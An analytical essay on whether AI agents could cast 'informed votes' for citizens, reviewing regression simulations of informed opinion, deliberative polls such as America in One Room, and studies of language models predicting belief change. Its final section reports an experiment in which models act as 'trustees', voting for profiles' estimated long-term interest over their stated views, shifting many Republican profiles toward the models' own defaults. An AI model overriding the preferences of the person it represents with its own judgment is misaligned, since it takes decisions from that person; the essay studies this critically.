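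The last term in the equation is an interaction, which lets knowledge affect drivers differently from non-drivers. A non-driver who learns more about the charge may find that it would improve her bus service, while a driver may find out how much she would pay. If *c* is 0.4 and *d* is −0.4, a driver's log-odds are −0.5 − 0.1*K*, so drivers who know more support the charge less.

| | Two right answers | Six right answers | Change in points |
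|---|---|---|---|
| People who do not drive | 43% | 71% | +28 |
| People who drive | 33% | 25% | −8 |
| The city, half of each | 38% | 48% | +10 |

Without the interaction, the model would have to fit one slope to both groups. That slope would probably be slightly positive, so the model would predict that drivers, too, would become more supportive of the charge as they learned more. The table also shows why overall support can change less than individual support. The average person's probability of supporting the charge changes by 18 points, but the city's support changes by only 10, because drivers and non-drivers move in opposite directions.

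### What the simulations found

In *Uninformed votes*, Bartels examined the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 and found that the average voter's probability of choosing a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from the fully informed estimate. Shortcuts therefore did not make up for missing knowledge, and the errors only partly cancelled out across voters. Ahlstrom-Vij reports that Democrats did almost two percentage points better than they would have if voters had been informed, and incumbents almost five points better. Even so, each election would have had the same winner with informed voters.

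*Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (Althaus 1998) examined policy opinions in American surveys from 1988 and 1992. It found that the public can look more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would if everyone were equally well informed. Althaus attributed this both to low average knowledge and to differences in knowledge between groups. In his 2003 book, as Ahlstrom-Vij summarises it, correcting for knowledge moved collective opinion by an average of 6.5 percentage points per question and individual opinion by 12.8. The estimated informed public was less conservative on the environment and equal rights, and more conservative on morality and the limits of government. The correction quite often changed the apparent majority or plurality.

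The difference between 6.5 and 12.8 presumably has the same cause as the difference between 10 and 18 in the invented city: people move in opposite directions. The smaller figure is enough for someone who wants to know what the public would think, but for someone who has to cast individual votes, the larger one is the relevant measure of how much is at stake.

Ahlstrom-Vij collects several simulations of this kind for elections with more parties, where informed voters have more options. Blais and colleagues simulated six Canadian elections with fully informed voters and found that the outcome would probably have changed in one. Oscarsson did the same for six Swedish elections and found that it would probably have changed in two. Hansen modelled two Danish elections and found that the same coalition would have governed, but the balance within it would have been quite different. In one of the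 Danish elections, doubling how much voters knew would have almost doubled support for the Conservatives.

All these simulations hold the parties and candidates fixed. Ahlstrom-Vij points out that if informed votes had decided the previous elections, parties would have changed their programmes to win those votes, and voters would have faced a different choice. He concludes that the long-run effect of informed voting could be larger than the effect in the simulations. That seems likely, but for the same reason nobody can estimate its size from data on elections in which parties competed for the votes people actually cast.

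### Counting modelled votes

Ahlstrom-Vij wants governments to consider using these estimates to decide elections. Under his "modelled democracy", everyone could still take part, but a voter would complete a long interview instead of marking a ballot. She would state her preferences, give her demographic details and answer questions about political events, people and procedures. A statistical model would then estimate how likely she would be to favour each option if she were informed, and the average of these probabilities across all voters would decide the outcome. He calls the idea radical, controversial and incomplete, and presents his paper as a pilot study.

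The philosopher Jason Brennan had briefly described a similar idea, "government by simulated oracle". In López-Guerra's account of it in *Democrats, Epistocrats, and the Enfranchisement Lottery*, voters would rank the options, give their demographic details and take a test of political knowledge. The authorities would identify the preferences of the most competent people in each demographic group and convert the group's incompetent votes into competent ones. Ahlstrom-Vij stresses that his own model estimates how opinion changes with knowledge across the whole range of scores, rather than simply giving everyone the opinions of the best informed. The model can therefore make a prediction even for groups in which hardly anyone scores full marks. That prediction is an extrapolation, however, and is least certain for the groups with the fewest high scorers, which depend on it most.

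Brennan calls such a system epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, while Ahlstrom-Vij calls his own version democracy because nobody loses the right to take part. He argues that people's informed preferences are their real ones, based partly on the regret they feel after backing a policy by mistake. López-Guerra treats the quiz as a competency test in either case. He grants that the simulated oracle avoids one familiar objection to such tests, that voters who pass would neglect the groups that fail more often. But whoever writes the questions could still bias them.

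Ahlstrom-Vij expects voters to accept the results because the interviews would make them feel heard. He cites research showing that people can accept a decision that goes against them if they think somebody listened. Marta's situation would be odder, because she would explain at length why she opposes the congestion charge and the authorities would then count her as partly in favour of it.

### The EU referendum model

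To show how his system would work, Ahlstrom-Vij imagined that a survey had replaced the United Kingdom's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. He used data from the British Election Study, which interviewed 2,194 people in 2017 and asked them how they had voted, along with six knowledge questions. He fitted a logistic regression to the 1,467 people with complete answers, 49.4% of whom had voted Remain. When he set everyone's knowledge to the maximum in the model, the predicted Remain share was 54.5%.

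He then changed what the model held constant. In one version, he left out party identity and union membership. In another, he added a scale of authoritarian attitudes, built from questions on the death penalty, stiffer sentences and whether young people respect traditional British values.

| What the model holds constant | Remain if informed | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 55.7% | +6.3 |
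| Demographics, party and union membership | 54.5% | +5.1 |
| All of these and authoritarian attitudes | 51.9% | +2.5 |

Remain lost the real referendum with 48.1%, so even the smallest of these effects would have reversed the result if it carried over to the whole electorate. Ahlstrom-Vij also let informed people abstain, which barely changed the outcome. He takes the models' agreement on direction as evidence that the finding is robust, and suggests that a real system could average the results of all reasonable models. But the largest effect is two and a half times the smallest, and the models all use the same sample, quiz and basic assumption about cause, so their agreement is no evidence that the assumption is right.

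Ahlstrom-Vij's appendix lists the knowledge score and the demographic variables as predictors, but no interactions between them. In such a model, more knowledge moves everyone towards Remain, whether fisherman or banker. That may be an acceptable simplification for a national total. However, he accepts that people divide more sharply along party lines as they become better informed, and a model without interactions cannot reproduce this because it moves supporters of every party in the same direction.

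Adding interactions takes more data. The model already estimates 67 quantities, and the rule of thumb he uses requires at least ten complete responses for each. Letting knowledge interact with every characteristic would raise the number of quantities to about 130 and the minimum to about 1,300 responses, only slightly fewer than the 1,467 he has.

### Whether knowledge causes the difference

People who do well on the political knowledge quiz may also be more interested in politics, have better memories, read other newspapers or have friends who argue about the news. Some of these things could affect their votes directly. The regression compares people of the same age, income and education, but it treats any remaining difference in votes between high and low scorers as an effect of knowledge. Political views can also affect knowledge. Someone who already supports the European Union may follow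 European politics more closely and so score higher.

Levendusky argued in *Rethinking the Role of Political Information* (2011) that political knowledge matters less than scholars had believed, and the blog post *What People Know isn't as Important as We Thought* (2011) presents his article as a challenge to the conventional wisdom. Ahlstrom-Vij responds to worries about omitted factors by saying that critics should name the missing variable so that researchers can build a better model, and that no electoral system could meet a demand for certainty. That is a fair reply to David Estlund's objection that some unknown bias might always remain. But Ahlstrom-Vij's referendum model leaves out interest in politics and reading habits, which are known and measurable.

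Another way to check the regression is to compare it with what happens when people do learn more. *Knowledge and collective preferences* (Sturgis, 2003) did this by applying the regression and a deliberative poll to the same respondents. Both methods indicated that political awareness has a strong effect across a range of prominent policy areas. This makes it harder to dismiss information effects as an artefact of the regression, but it is much weaker evidence that the regression correctly identifies which individuals would change their minds.

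The quiz may also identify partisans. According to Zaller, people who follow politics closely are better at recognising which messages come from their own side and rejecting the rest. Raising Marta's score might therefore show her agent how she would vote if she followed her party more faithfully. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that Zaller's informed citizens choose among the positions of political elites according to their own values, and so make sensible use of specialists who share those values. That may be right, but on this account a higher score partly measures how well a person takes advice, and the estimate is only as good as the advice available.

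### What the quiz measures

The ideal behind these models is extremely demanding. *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* quotes Mansbridge's 1983 description of the preferences people would have with perfect information, including what they would learn by living out each choice before making it. The referendum model measures knowledge with six survey questions. Ahlstrom-Vij discarded two because they were too easy, so a respondent needed only four right answers to be "fully informed". The highest possible score on his scale is 0.83, which is less than one standard deviation above the average if the scale has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as such scales usually do.

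Ahlstrom-Vij defends short quizzes as indicators of wider knowledge, since people who can name several foreign leaders probably know a lot more about politics. Delli Carpini and Keeter found that scales of as few as five questions correlate with interviewers' impressions of how informed people are, and that people who know a lot about one area of politics tend to know a lot about others. Ahlstrom-Vij also points out that Althaus found larger individual effects among groups that tend to know less, such as high-school dropouts and poor people, and smaller ones among the affluent and college-educated. This last finding is weaker support than it seems, because someone with a low score has further to go to reach the maximum, so the model will usually change her answer more whatever the quiz measures.

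Some critics say that quizzes test only technical knowledge and miss what people learn by going hungry or facing racism. Ahlstrom-Vij answers that the model holds income and race constant, so its estimate keeps what each person has learned from experience and adds the technical knowledge. This answer works to the extent that demographics predict experience, which they do only roughly.

General knowledge is a reasonable stand-in for knowledge of a specific issue when researchers compare large groups. But Marta could name the whole cabinet and still believe that revenue from the congestion charge goes into the general budget. If she answers every survey question correctly, *K* is at its maximum and the model makes no correction, although she is wrong about the one fact that decides her vote. A neighbour who gets most of the questions wrong but has read the ordinance would get a large correction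 that she doesn't need.

A designer could write a different quiz for each subject. Sturgis, Cooper and Fife-Schaw (2005), in *Attitudes to biotechnology*, applied the idea of a better-informed public to biotechnology, where the usual concern is whether people understand basic science. For a city ballot, the quiz would have to cover the revenue, the exemptions and the expected effect on traffic, and enough residents would have to answer it before the vote. By the rule of thumb above, a model like the one for the referendum needs at least 670 complete responses, and a ballot with hundreds of items would need that many for each item.

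### What makes it the same person

Every model also has to specify what stays the same about Marta when her knowledge changes. Ahlstrom-Vij rejects holding nothing constant, because the model would then give everyone the average effect rather than one specific to Marta. He also rejects holding all her attitudes constant, because her opinion of the charge is one of them and so could not change. He instead holds constant her demographics and a few characteristics that reflect broader commitments, such as party, religion and union membership.

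He would rather not control for authoritarian attitudes, even though they predict votes well. He argues that people may be born with a tendency towards authoritarianism, but that whether it develops depends partly on their environment, including how informed they become early in life. Controlling for these attitudes would therefore hide part of the effect of knowledge on votes.

That argument changes what the model estimates. An informed vote keeps the citizen's present values, whereas Ahlstrom-Vij's preferred model allows for the values she might have developed if she had been well informed since her youth. For a 50-year-old who favours the death penalty, those may be the values of a rather different person. If Ahlstrom-Vij's scale measures values that facts would not change, the model that includes it comes closer to the informed vote, and the effect in the referendum is 2.5 points instead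 of 5.1. If learning more would make some people less punitive this year, 5.1 may be closer to the effect of an informed vote. The survey data include only one interview per person, so they cannot distinguish these possibilities.

### From a public to one citizen

Suppose all these problems had been solved and the invented equation for the congestion charge were exactly right. A non-driver with two right answers would then have a 71% chance of supporting the charge if she were informed. Modelled democracy can add 0.71 to one side and 0.29 to the other, but a personal agent has to cast a whole vote. If it votes yes for everyone with her profile, it will be wrong for 29 people in every hundred.

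The agent can also ask her how she would vote today, which is information the model doesn't use. Suppose she says no. Of every hundred people like her, 43 support the charge now and 71 would support it if informed. If none of the current supporters would switch to opposing it, 28 of the 57 opponents would change their minds. Her chance of an informed yes is therefore roughly 50%, not 71%, because the 71% includes people who already support the charge.

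By the same calculation, the referendum result is much less useful to an individual. In the main model, informing everyone raises Remain's share by 5.1 points. Leave voters made up 50.6% of the sample, so about one in ten of them would switch, which is enough to reverse a close referendum. But an agent with no information about its owner except that she voted Leave would still have about a 90% chance of matching her informed vote if it voted Leave again. Her quiz score and demographics would improve the estimate somewhat, though Ahlstrom-Vij's results show that much of the improvement would depend on which variables the designer chose.

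Errors in individual estimates can cancel out in a citywide total, but they still matter a great deal to each voter. If a model overstates informed support by 20 points for half the city and understates it by 20 points for the other half, its citywide total is correct but every individual estimate is wrong, including Marta's.

This kind of error probably affects Marta. She drives to work, and if she got two answers right, the invented model lowers her estimated chance of supporting the charge from 33% to 25%. Her agent would keep voting no, even though she would vote yes if she knew about the bus fund. The model is right about drivers in general but has no variable for her concern for neighbours who depend on buses.

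Adding variables helps only up to a point. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics define more than a million different profiles, so a survey of a few thousand people will contain hardly anyone who matches Marta on all of them. The designer therefore has to assume that the effects of separate characteristics add up, with a few interactions if there is enough data to estimate them. If the designer also includes her attitudes to buses and road charges, the model will hold constant opinions that information might change, which is the problem Ahlstrom-Vij described.

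The method also gives the agent little to tell her. It could report that people with her age, income and commute who do better on a political quiz tend to vote differently. But that includes no facts about the charge, such as the bus fund, so she has nothing to look up and no reason of her own to change her vote.

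## How people change their minds when informed, and whether a model can predict it

The regression method compares different people, so it doesn't track how anyone's views change as they learn. A more direct approach is to poll a group of citizens, inform them, and then poll them again. Political scientists do this with deliberative polls, which James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), the goal is to find out what a representative sample of the public would think about an issue if they had the time and resources to consider it more deeply. An agent that casts informed votes would have to predict what one citizen would think after such a poll, though that citizen never took part in one.

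### How a deliberative poll works

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. Organisers first give a random sample an ordinary opinion survey. An advisory committee whose members hold different views checks the briefing materials for balance and accuracy. The participants then meet in one place, usually for a long weekend. They discuss the arguments for and against each proposal in small groups, each with a moderator trained not to hint at their own views. The groups also agree on questions for panels of competing experts. Before the participants leave, they answer the same survey again.

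The groups never vote or try to reach a consensus, and everyone answers the survey confidentially, which reduces the pressure to go along with the majority. Where possible, a control group answers both surveys but gets no briefing or organised discussions. If only the participants change their minds, the weekend is a more likely cause than the news.

### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States gathered in Dallas for a deliberative poll called America in One Room. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, had recruited them from its nationally representative panel, along with a control group of 844. From Thursday to Sunday, the participants met in groups of about 13 to discuss 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly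 favour). All but three participants stayed to the end.

Some of the changes were very large.

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
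| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

The control group's views hardly changed. The participants as a group moved left on immigration and right on the economy, so the weekend didn't make everyone more liberal or more conservative.

Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised, with most Republicans and most Democrats on opposite sides and at least 15% of each party at opposite ends of the scale. On 20 of these, the parties moved significantly closer together than in the control group, or ended up on the same side. *Deliberation Can Save Democracy*, the organisers' account for general readers in Persuasion, gives the number as 26. In the academic article, the figure of 26 applies only to people who began at 0 or 10, the ends of the scale. These people could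 move only towards the middle, but they moved further than people with equally extreme views in the control group.

The participants also became less hostile to the other party. On a "feeling thermometer", where higher numbers are warmer, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33 and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35, while the control group's ratings stayed the same. Fishkin and colleagues explain this by the contact hypothesis, which holds that members of hostile groups come to like each other more if they meet as equals and work on a common task. If that is right, a briefing document could not have had the same effect. Discussion may also have influenced opinions on policy, since many participants had relatives or acquaintances who were undocumented immigrants, and their experiences came up in the groups.

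### Whether the changes lasted

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed both groups again over the following year. They combined answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, but had risen to 4.01 ten months later. The long-term effects on policy opinions seemed to disappear when the researchers compared these changes with the control group's. Feelings about the other party also largely reverted.

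Surprisingly, in October 2020 Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28 points among the participants but by only 4 in the control group. The weekend doesn't explain the whole gap, because the participants had started out somewhat more liberal and better educated than the control group. To adjust for such differences, the researchers used information about people from before the event to model the control group's votes, then applied the model to the participants. Participants with middling policy scores were still more likely to choose Biden than the model predicted. The researchers think the weekend made people more engaged, since participants followed the campaign more closely and knew more about politics ten months later. That is plausible, but a change in how people approach politics is harder to build into an agent than a fact about a policy.

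Fishkin and colleagues do not think the return to earlier opinions undermines deliberative polls as a form of consultation, because they want to know what people think while the arguments are fresh. They expect memories to fade as people go back to their usual friends and news sources. But someone designing an agent has to decide which answer it should predict. If Marta learns in September that the congestion charge pays for buses and has forgotten it by July, her September answer is closer to her informed vote. If she still remembers the bus fund in July but has since heard a good argument against the charge, her July answer is closer. A survey that records only her opinion cannot distinguish the two cases.

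### How much people can learn in a weekend

A few days may also be too short to make anyone well informed. The sessions in Dallas lasted 90 minutes each. If each of the five subjects had one group discussion and one session with experts, participants spent 15 hours on 47 proposals, or about 19 minutes on each. That is much more than most voters spend, but setting everyone's quiz score to the maximum in a regression simulates a more thorough education. The event didn't cover which parties controlled the House and the Senate, and participants were no better at identifying them at the end of the weekend than before.

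Fishkin's own standard emphasizes how people reason more than how much information they have. Colorado Politics (2026) quotes him as writing that people who truly deliberate not only acquire information but also weigh the competing arguments and judge what should be done. People can do that without becoming experts, but even if they carefully weigh every argument they hear, they can miss a decisive fact that nobody in the room mentioned.

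### Information without discussion

An agent can more easily give Marta a briefing, or simulate her reading one, than give her a weekend in Dallas. Fishkin and colleagues doubt that a briefing is enough. They report that in earlier deliberative polls that tested the parts of the procedure separately, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. They also warn that information may "backfire" among partisans, making them hold their original views more firmly, but the evidence for this is weak. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter found essentially no backfire across 52 issues and 10,100 participants, according to *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026).

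A 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, also suggests that information can matter without much discussion. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among panel members who chose a side, 57.0% initially wanted to resume. This rose to 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and was 59.2% after a three-day deliberative session, so the small net change came before the session. Many people may still have switched in opposite directions during those three days, but this can't be checked because the organisers released individual records only for the first survey.

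In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the United Kingdom about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Participants rated a statement on each topic on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments and rated it again, without any discussion. Average support for a basic income fell by about 0.4 points, although the distribution of opinions across the three topics did not change much. Reading a few comments can therefore change opinions on some subjects. But the researchers chose the comments partly for their persuasiveness, and told participants afterwards that some might have contained false information, so people who changed their minds did not necessarily end up with more informed opinions.

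### Average change and individual change

The results of deliberative polls are usually averages, which can hide most of the change in individual answers. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analysed three large deliberative polling events and found that participants changed places relative to one another instead of all shifting together. In the America in One Room data, Wali and Tayyab found that the average answer to five questions about political opponents fell by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while individual answers moved up or down by an average of 2.09 points. Some of this movement is probably noise, since people often answer the same survey question differently two weeks later even without deliberating.

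Suppose a deliberative poll on the congestion charge raises support from 40 to 50 in every hundred residents, with 20 opponents becoming supporters and 10 supporters becoming opponents. An agent that left everyone's vote unchanged would predict 70 of the hundred votes correctly. An agent that knew the size of the average shift, but not who had moved, might switch ten opponents at random. It would get the total right but would predict only about 67 votes correctly on average. To do better than leaving votes unchanged, a designer needs information about who changes their mind, which the average shift doesn't provide.

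That may depend partly on chance. *Beyond Polarization* also found that support expressed in the discussions strongly predicted how opinions changed, especially when the arguments were well justified. Marta might leave with a different opinion if her group happened to include an eloquent bus driver rather than an eloquent shopkeeper. If so, even a perfect model of Marta could give only the probability that she would support the charge after deliberating.

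### Testing models against America in One Room

Wali and Tayyab used the Dallas data to test whether language models change their answers as people do. For each participant, they wrote a persona with 13 attributes, such as party, age, race, income and state, and told the model to answer survey questions as that person. They then asked the same questions again with a balanced briefing on the issues added to the prompt. The model never had access to its first answer. They kept 72 of the original survey's 107 items, all of which measured substantive opinions and had answers from before and after the weekend.

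GPT-5.1 answered all 72 questions as each of the 526 personas. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 20 questions as each of the 526, and the other three models answered 20 questions as each of 100 personas. The main results concern the five questions about political opponents, such as whether "they just don't know enough".

| | Personas or people | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| People in Dallas | 526 | −0.21 |
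| GPT-5.1 | 526 | +0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 526 | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100 | +0.02 |

On this measure, people became slightly less hostile, while GPT-5.1's answers became more hostile. Three models showed the same shift as people, but five to seven times as large. DeepSeek V3's answers hardly changed, yet it was the only model whose average did not differ significantly from the human one. An average change of 0.21 is so small that a model can look fairly accurate by predicting no change for anyone.

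The average is flawed because Wali and Tayyab did not reverse one of its five questions. A higher score means more hostility on four of them, but less on the fifth, which asks whether opponents have good reasons for their views. People's answers to the fifth rose by 1.01 points, which cancelled about half of the fall in hostility on the others. With that question reversed, the human change is about −0.62, compared with +0.53 for GPT-5.1 and −1.31 for Gemini. GPT-5.1 still moves in the wrong direction, but Gemini's change is now about twice the human one, down from more than six times.

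It is also unclear who "those people" in the questions are. Fishkin and colleagues describe them as people "who disagree with you strongly". Wali and Tayyab take them to be the opposing party, but kept the vague phrase in the main test. When they named the party instead, GPT-5.1's change fell to +0.24, and Gemini's change for the same Democratic and Republican personas went from about −1.5 to −0.34. So much of Gemini's exaggeration depended on the wording.

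The answers of both GPT-5.1 and Gemini moved by −0.75 even when Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with Wikipedia articles on unrelated subjects such as pasta, gardening and chess. Adding almost any text to the prompt may change a model's answer, so a change after a briefing is not good evidence that the model has taken the facts into account. An agent's designer would need a similar control with irrelevant text to separate the effect of the facts from the effect of adding text.

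People in Dallas had also spent a weekend talking to their opponents, while the models got only the text. If that contact made people less hostile, a model that accurately simulated reading the briefing should not have reproduced the effect, so these five questions are a poor test of whether a model can predict informed votes. When Wali and Tayyab added simulated comments from other participants, GPT-5.1's change shrank to +0.17, closer to the human figure, while Gemini's exaggeration nearly tripled. The models also had to answer with only a number, and GPT-5.1 ran with its reasoning turned off. Letting Gemini reason step by step did not remove its exaggeration.

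### Policy questions and stereotypes

The 47 policy questions are closer to what a voting agent would face. GPT-5.1's average moved in the opposite direction from people's on 12 of them, which is better than on the questions about opponents, where it moved the wrong way on four of five. But an agent that got the direction wrong on a quarter of policy questions would still be a bad guide to informed opinion. Some human averages may have barely moved, and getting their direction wrong would matter little.

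GPT-5.1 also greatly underestimated how far individuals move. About 48% of people's answers on policy changed by at least two points, compared with 8% of GPT-5.1's. On the questions about opponents, Wali and Tayyab compared each persona's answers with those of the real person it represented. When both changed, they moved in opposite directions 53% of the time on average, which is slightly worse than chance.

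Wali and Tayyab call their explanation "self-sycophancy": the model conforms to its stereotype of the persona instead of reasoning from the briefing. In one test, they gave Gemini the personas of Democrats with only the party label changed to Republican, which altered the average change by 0.38 points. They acknowledge that their evidence comes only from the models' answers and cannot show what happens inside the models. Still, an agent that has Marta recorded as a middle-aged driver might update her views as it would a stereotypical driver's, whatever the ordinance meant to her.

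### When the model knows the starting opinion

Wali and Tayyab's personas did not include the participants' initial opinions, which a real agent could ask for. Pohl and colleagues included them when they had six models predict how each person in their Reddit experiment would answer after reading three comments. The models also received the comments, the person's familiarity with the topic, and a description based on demographics and a short personality test.

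Five of the six models showed no significant bias on average, but their errors for individuals were considerable. On the five-point scale, the average error ranged from 0.64 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.90 for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-5 Mini had the second-largest individual error, 0.82 points, but the smallest average bias, 0.01, because its errors went in both directions and cancelled out.

The models needed people's real initial answers to predict their final ones. When they had to guess the initial answers from demographics and personality, they failed, and their predictions of the final answers differed significantly from people's. Removing the demographics and personality scores while keeping the initial answers made no consistent difference. This is encouraging because a personal agent can ask Marta what she thinks, but much of the models' apparent success may come from repeating the answers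 they were given. The right comparison for a designer is with an agent that predicts no change. If the model's error is larger than that agent's, trying to inform the vote has made it less accurate.

The models also predicted changes more often than people made them, but the predicted changes were usually smaller than the real ones. People disagreed a good deal about which comments were most convincing, while each model tended to rank the same ones highly for everybody. A model's ranking barely correlated with that of the person it was simulating. So an agent might correctly predict that Marta will become a little more favourable to the charge, yet be no better than chance at picking the argument that would persuade her.

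### Newer models and richer data

These models are no longer the newest. Jang and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, on the South Korean reactor poll. For each model, they built 498 agents from real participants' records, matching the panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments, then debated in groups of six for three rounds.

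Before reading anything, between 29% and 89% of the agents that chose a side wanted to resume construction, depending on the model, compared with 57% of the real panel. Reading the summaries reduced support in five of the six models, whereas the panel's support rose slightly after it received information. GPT-6-luna's share fell from 69.5% to 63.3%, which brought it closer to the panel's 59.3% even though the panel's support had risen. By the end of the debate, all six models had a majority for halting construction. Yet when Jang and colleagues asked the models directly, without a persona, all six correctly identified that the real panel had recommended resuming it.

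Most of the movement did not depend on the debate either. When each agent could see only its own earlier contributions, the final results differed from those of the debates by at most 9 percentage points. Agents were also less likely to switch sides when an argument came from a fellow participant than when the same argument had no source. When the researchers labelled the argument as the agent's own previous statement, 81% to 93% switched. This is worrying for a personal agent that keeps a record of its past reasoning, because a mistake in that record might influence later votes more than new information does.

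These agents were given only each participant's age, sex, province, occupation and party. Telling them the participant's initial answer brought the final totals closer to the real ones, but mostly because the agents adopted that answer. The debates were also much simpler than the real three-day session, which had expert presentations and moderators. The test shows that newer models fail with so little personal information, but not how they would do with more detailed profiles.

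Park and colleagues' two-hour interviews are the obvious candidate, since they made predictions of people's existing answers much more accurate. But an interview records what Marta thinks now and some of her reasons, and may not cover what she would do if one of those reasons turned out to be false. A suitable test would be to interview several hundred people, have the model predict each person's answer after a briefing, and then brief a randomly chosen half. Comparing the predictions with the briefed half's answers would show whether the model had correctly predicted who would change their minds, which a correct citywide total cannot establish, while the other half would show how much answers change without a briefing.

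## Language models told to vote in the citizen's long-term interest

An agent that voted for whatever was best for Marta would not have to predict how she might change her mind. Fulay and colleagues tested this approach in 2025 by having language models vote on behalf of a hundred invented Americans. The researchers call the model a delegate when it predicts how each person would vote, and a trustee when it votes for the result it estimates would leave that person better off over the coming decades.

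### The experiment

The voters were biographies that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote from lists of demographic features. Thirty-nine were Democrats, 36 were Republicans and 25 were independents. One voter, Carlos Ramirez, is a 29-year-old manager at a technology firm who lives with his younger brother in San Diego, volunteers at his church and cares about immigration reform.

The models voted on fifteen policies, each described in one sentence. Ten were contested, such as raising the minimum wage, regulating abortion more strictly and giving everyone over 65 a government pension. The researchers judged that experts largely agree on the other five: restricting carbon emissions, allowing genetically modified food, keeping tariffs low, adding fluoride to water and requiring vaccination for school. Every policy also had a reversed wording. For example, a voter who said yes to mandatory sex education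 should say no to leaving it to parents.

Fulay and colleagues used four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku. For the mirrored votes, they gave each model a biography and asked in five ways how the person would vote. For the interest-based votes, they used six prompts that asked the model to score the person's well-being under each result from 0 to 100, then used a formula to turn the scores into a vote. They also asked each model, without any biography, whether it would support the policy and whether the policy would benefit "society as a whole". Its answer is the model default.

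### Two formulas with the same symbol

Three of the six prompts ask for a score for each of six consecutive five-year periods, thirty years in all. If *u*₀ is the score for the first period and *u*₅ the score for the last, the total is

*U* = *u*₀ + α*u*₁ + α²*u*₂ + α³*u*₃ + α⁴*u*₄ + α⁵*u*₅

The agent calculates *U* for yes and for no, and votes yes if the total for yes is higher. The parameter α ranges from 0, where only the first five years count, to 1, where all six periods count equally.

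The other three prompts ask for just one short-term and one long-term score, and the total is

*U* = α × *u*(short) + (1 − α) × *u*(long)

In this formula, α is the weight on the short term, so the long term doesn't count when α is 1. Raising α makes an agent that uses the short-term and long-term scores less patient, but it makes an agent that uses five-year periods more patient.

Suppose a colleague of Marta's drives to work now but will soon retire, sell his car and depend on the bus. An agent scores the congestion charge at 40 for yes and 60 for no in the short term, and at 80 for yes and 50 for no in the long term. If α is the weight on the short-term scores, the total for yes is 40α + 80(1 − α), or 80 − 40α, and the total for no is 60α + 50(1 − α), or 50 + 10α. The agent therefore votes yes when α is below 0.6.

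Now suppose the agent scores the outcomes for the same man in five-year periods. It gives yes 40 in the first period, 60 in the second and 80 in each of the next four. It gives no 60, then 55, then 50 in each of the next four. The agent votes yes when α is above about 0.54. With α at 0.9, it would vote yes with this formula and no with the other, although its estimate of how the charge would affect him is much the same.

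The paper is hard to follow because one caption describes α as the weight on the short term, while another uses α = 1 for the long-term results. The researchers averaged the two methods, so they presumably reversed one of the scales first. Even then, "long-term" has two meanings, since the five-year formula at its most long-term setting weights the near future equally with later years, while the other formula gives it no weight. The thirty-year horizon is also odd for the 20 profiles aged 65 or over. At that setting, the five-year formula gives a 75-year-old's well-being at 100 as much weight as her well-being next year, unless the model's scores already account for her likely death.

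The appendix gives two real examples of the scoring. Margaret, a "staunch Republican" in poor health, supports her daughter and grandchildren. GPT-4o predicted that she would vote against a universal pension because she believes in self-reliance. Acting as her trustee, it scored the outcome with the pension at 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term, compared with 50 and 40 without it, so it would vote yes however the two terms were weighted. Maria, another Republican, looks after her elderly parents. Claude scored her outcome with universal healthcare at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, compared with 75 and 50 without it, so her trustee would vote yes only if the short term had less than half the weight.

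Maria's biography doesn't determine whether that weight should be 0.4 or 0.6, so a designer has to choose it or ask her. Claude also mentions in its reasoning for her that a no vote fits her Republican values, so the scores may not measure welfare alone.

### How far the votes moved

On the contested policies, interest-based votes agreed with the model's default position more often than mirrored votes did. When the researchers weighted the long term heavily, agreement rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet, 65% to 78% for Claude Haiku, 63% to 83% for GPT-4o and 62% to 73% for GPT-4o mini. Averaged over the four models, support for more immigration, which all four favor by default, rose from 59% to 92%.

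The change was very uneven across the profiles.

| Profiles | Mirrored votes that match the default | Long-term interest votes that match it |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

On contested policies, then, an agent that switched from mirroring citizens to voting in their long-term interest would hardly change a typical independent's votes but would change many Republicans' votes. Whether that wrongs Republicans is a moral question that cannot be answered from the figures. Democrats' votes moved slightly away from the default, so the models did not push everyone towards it.

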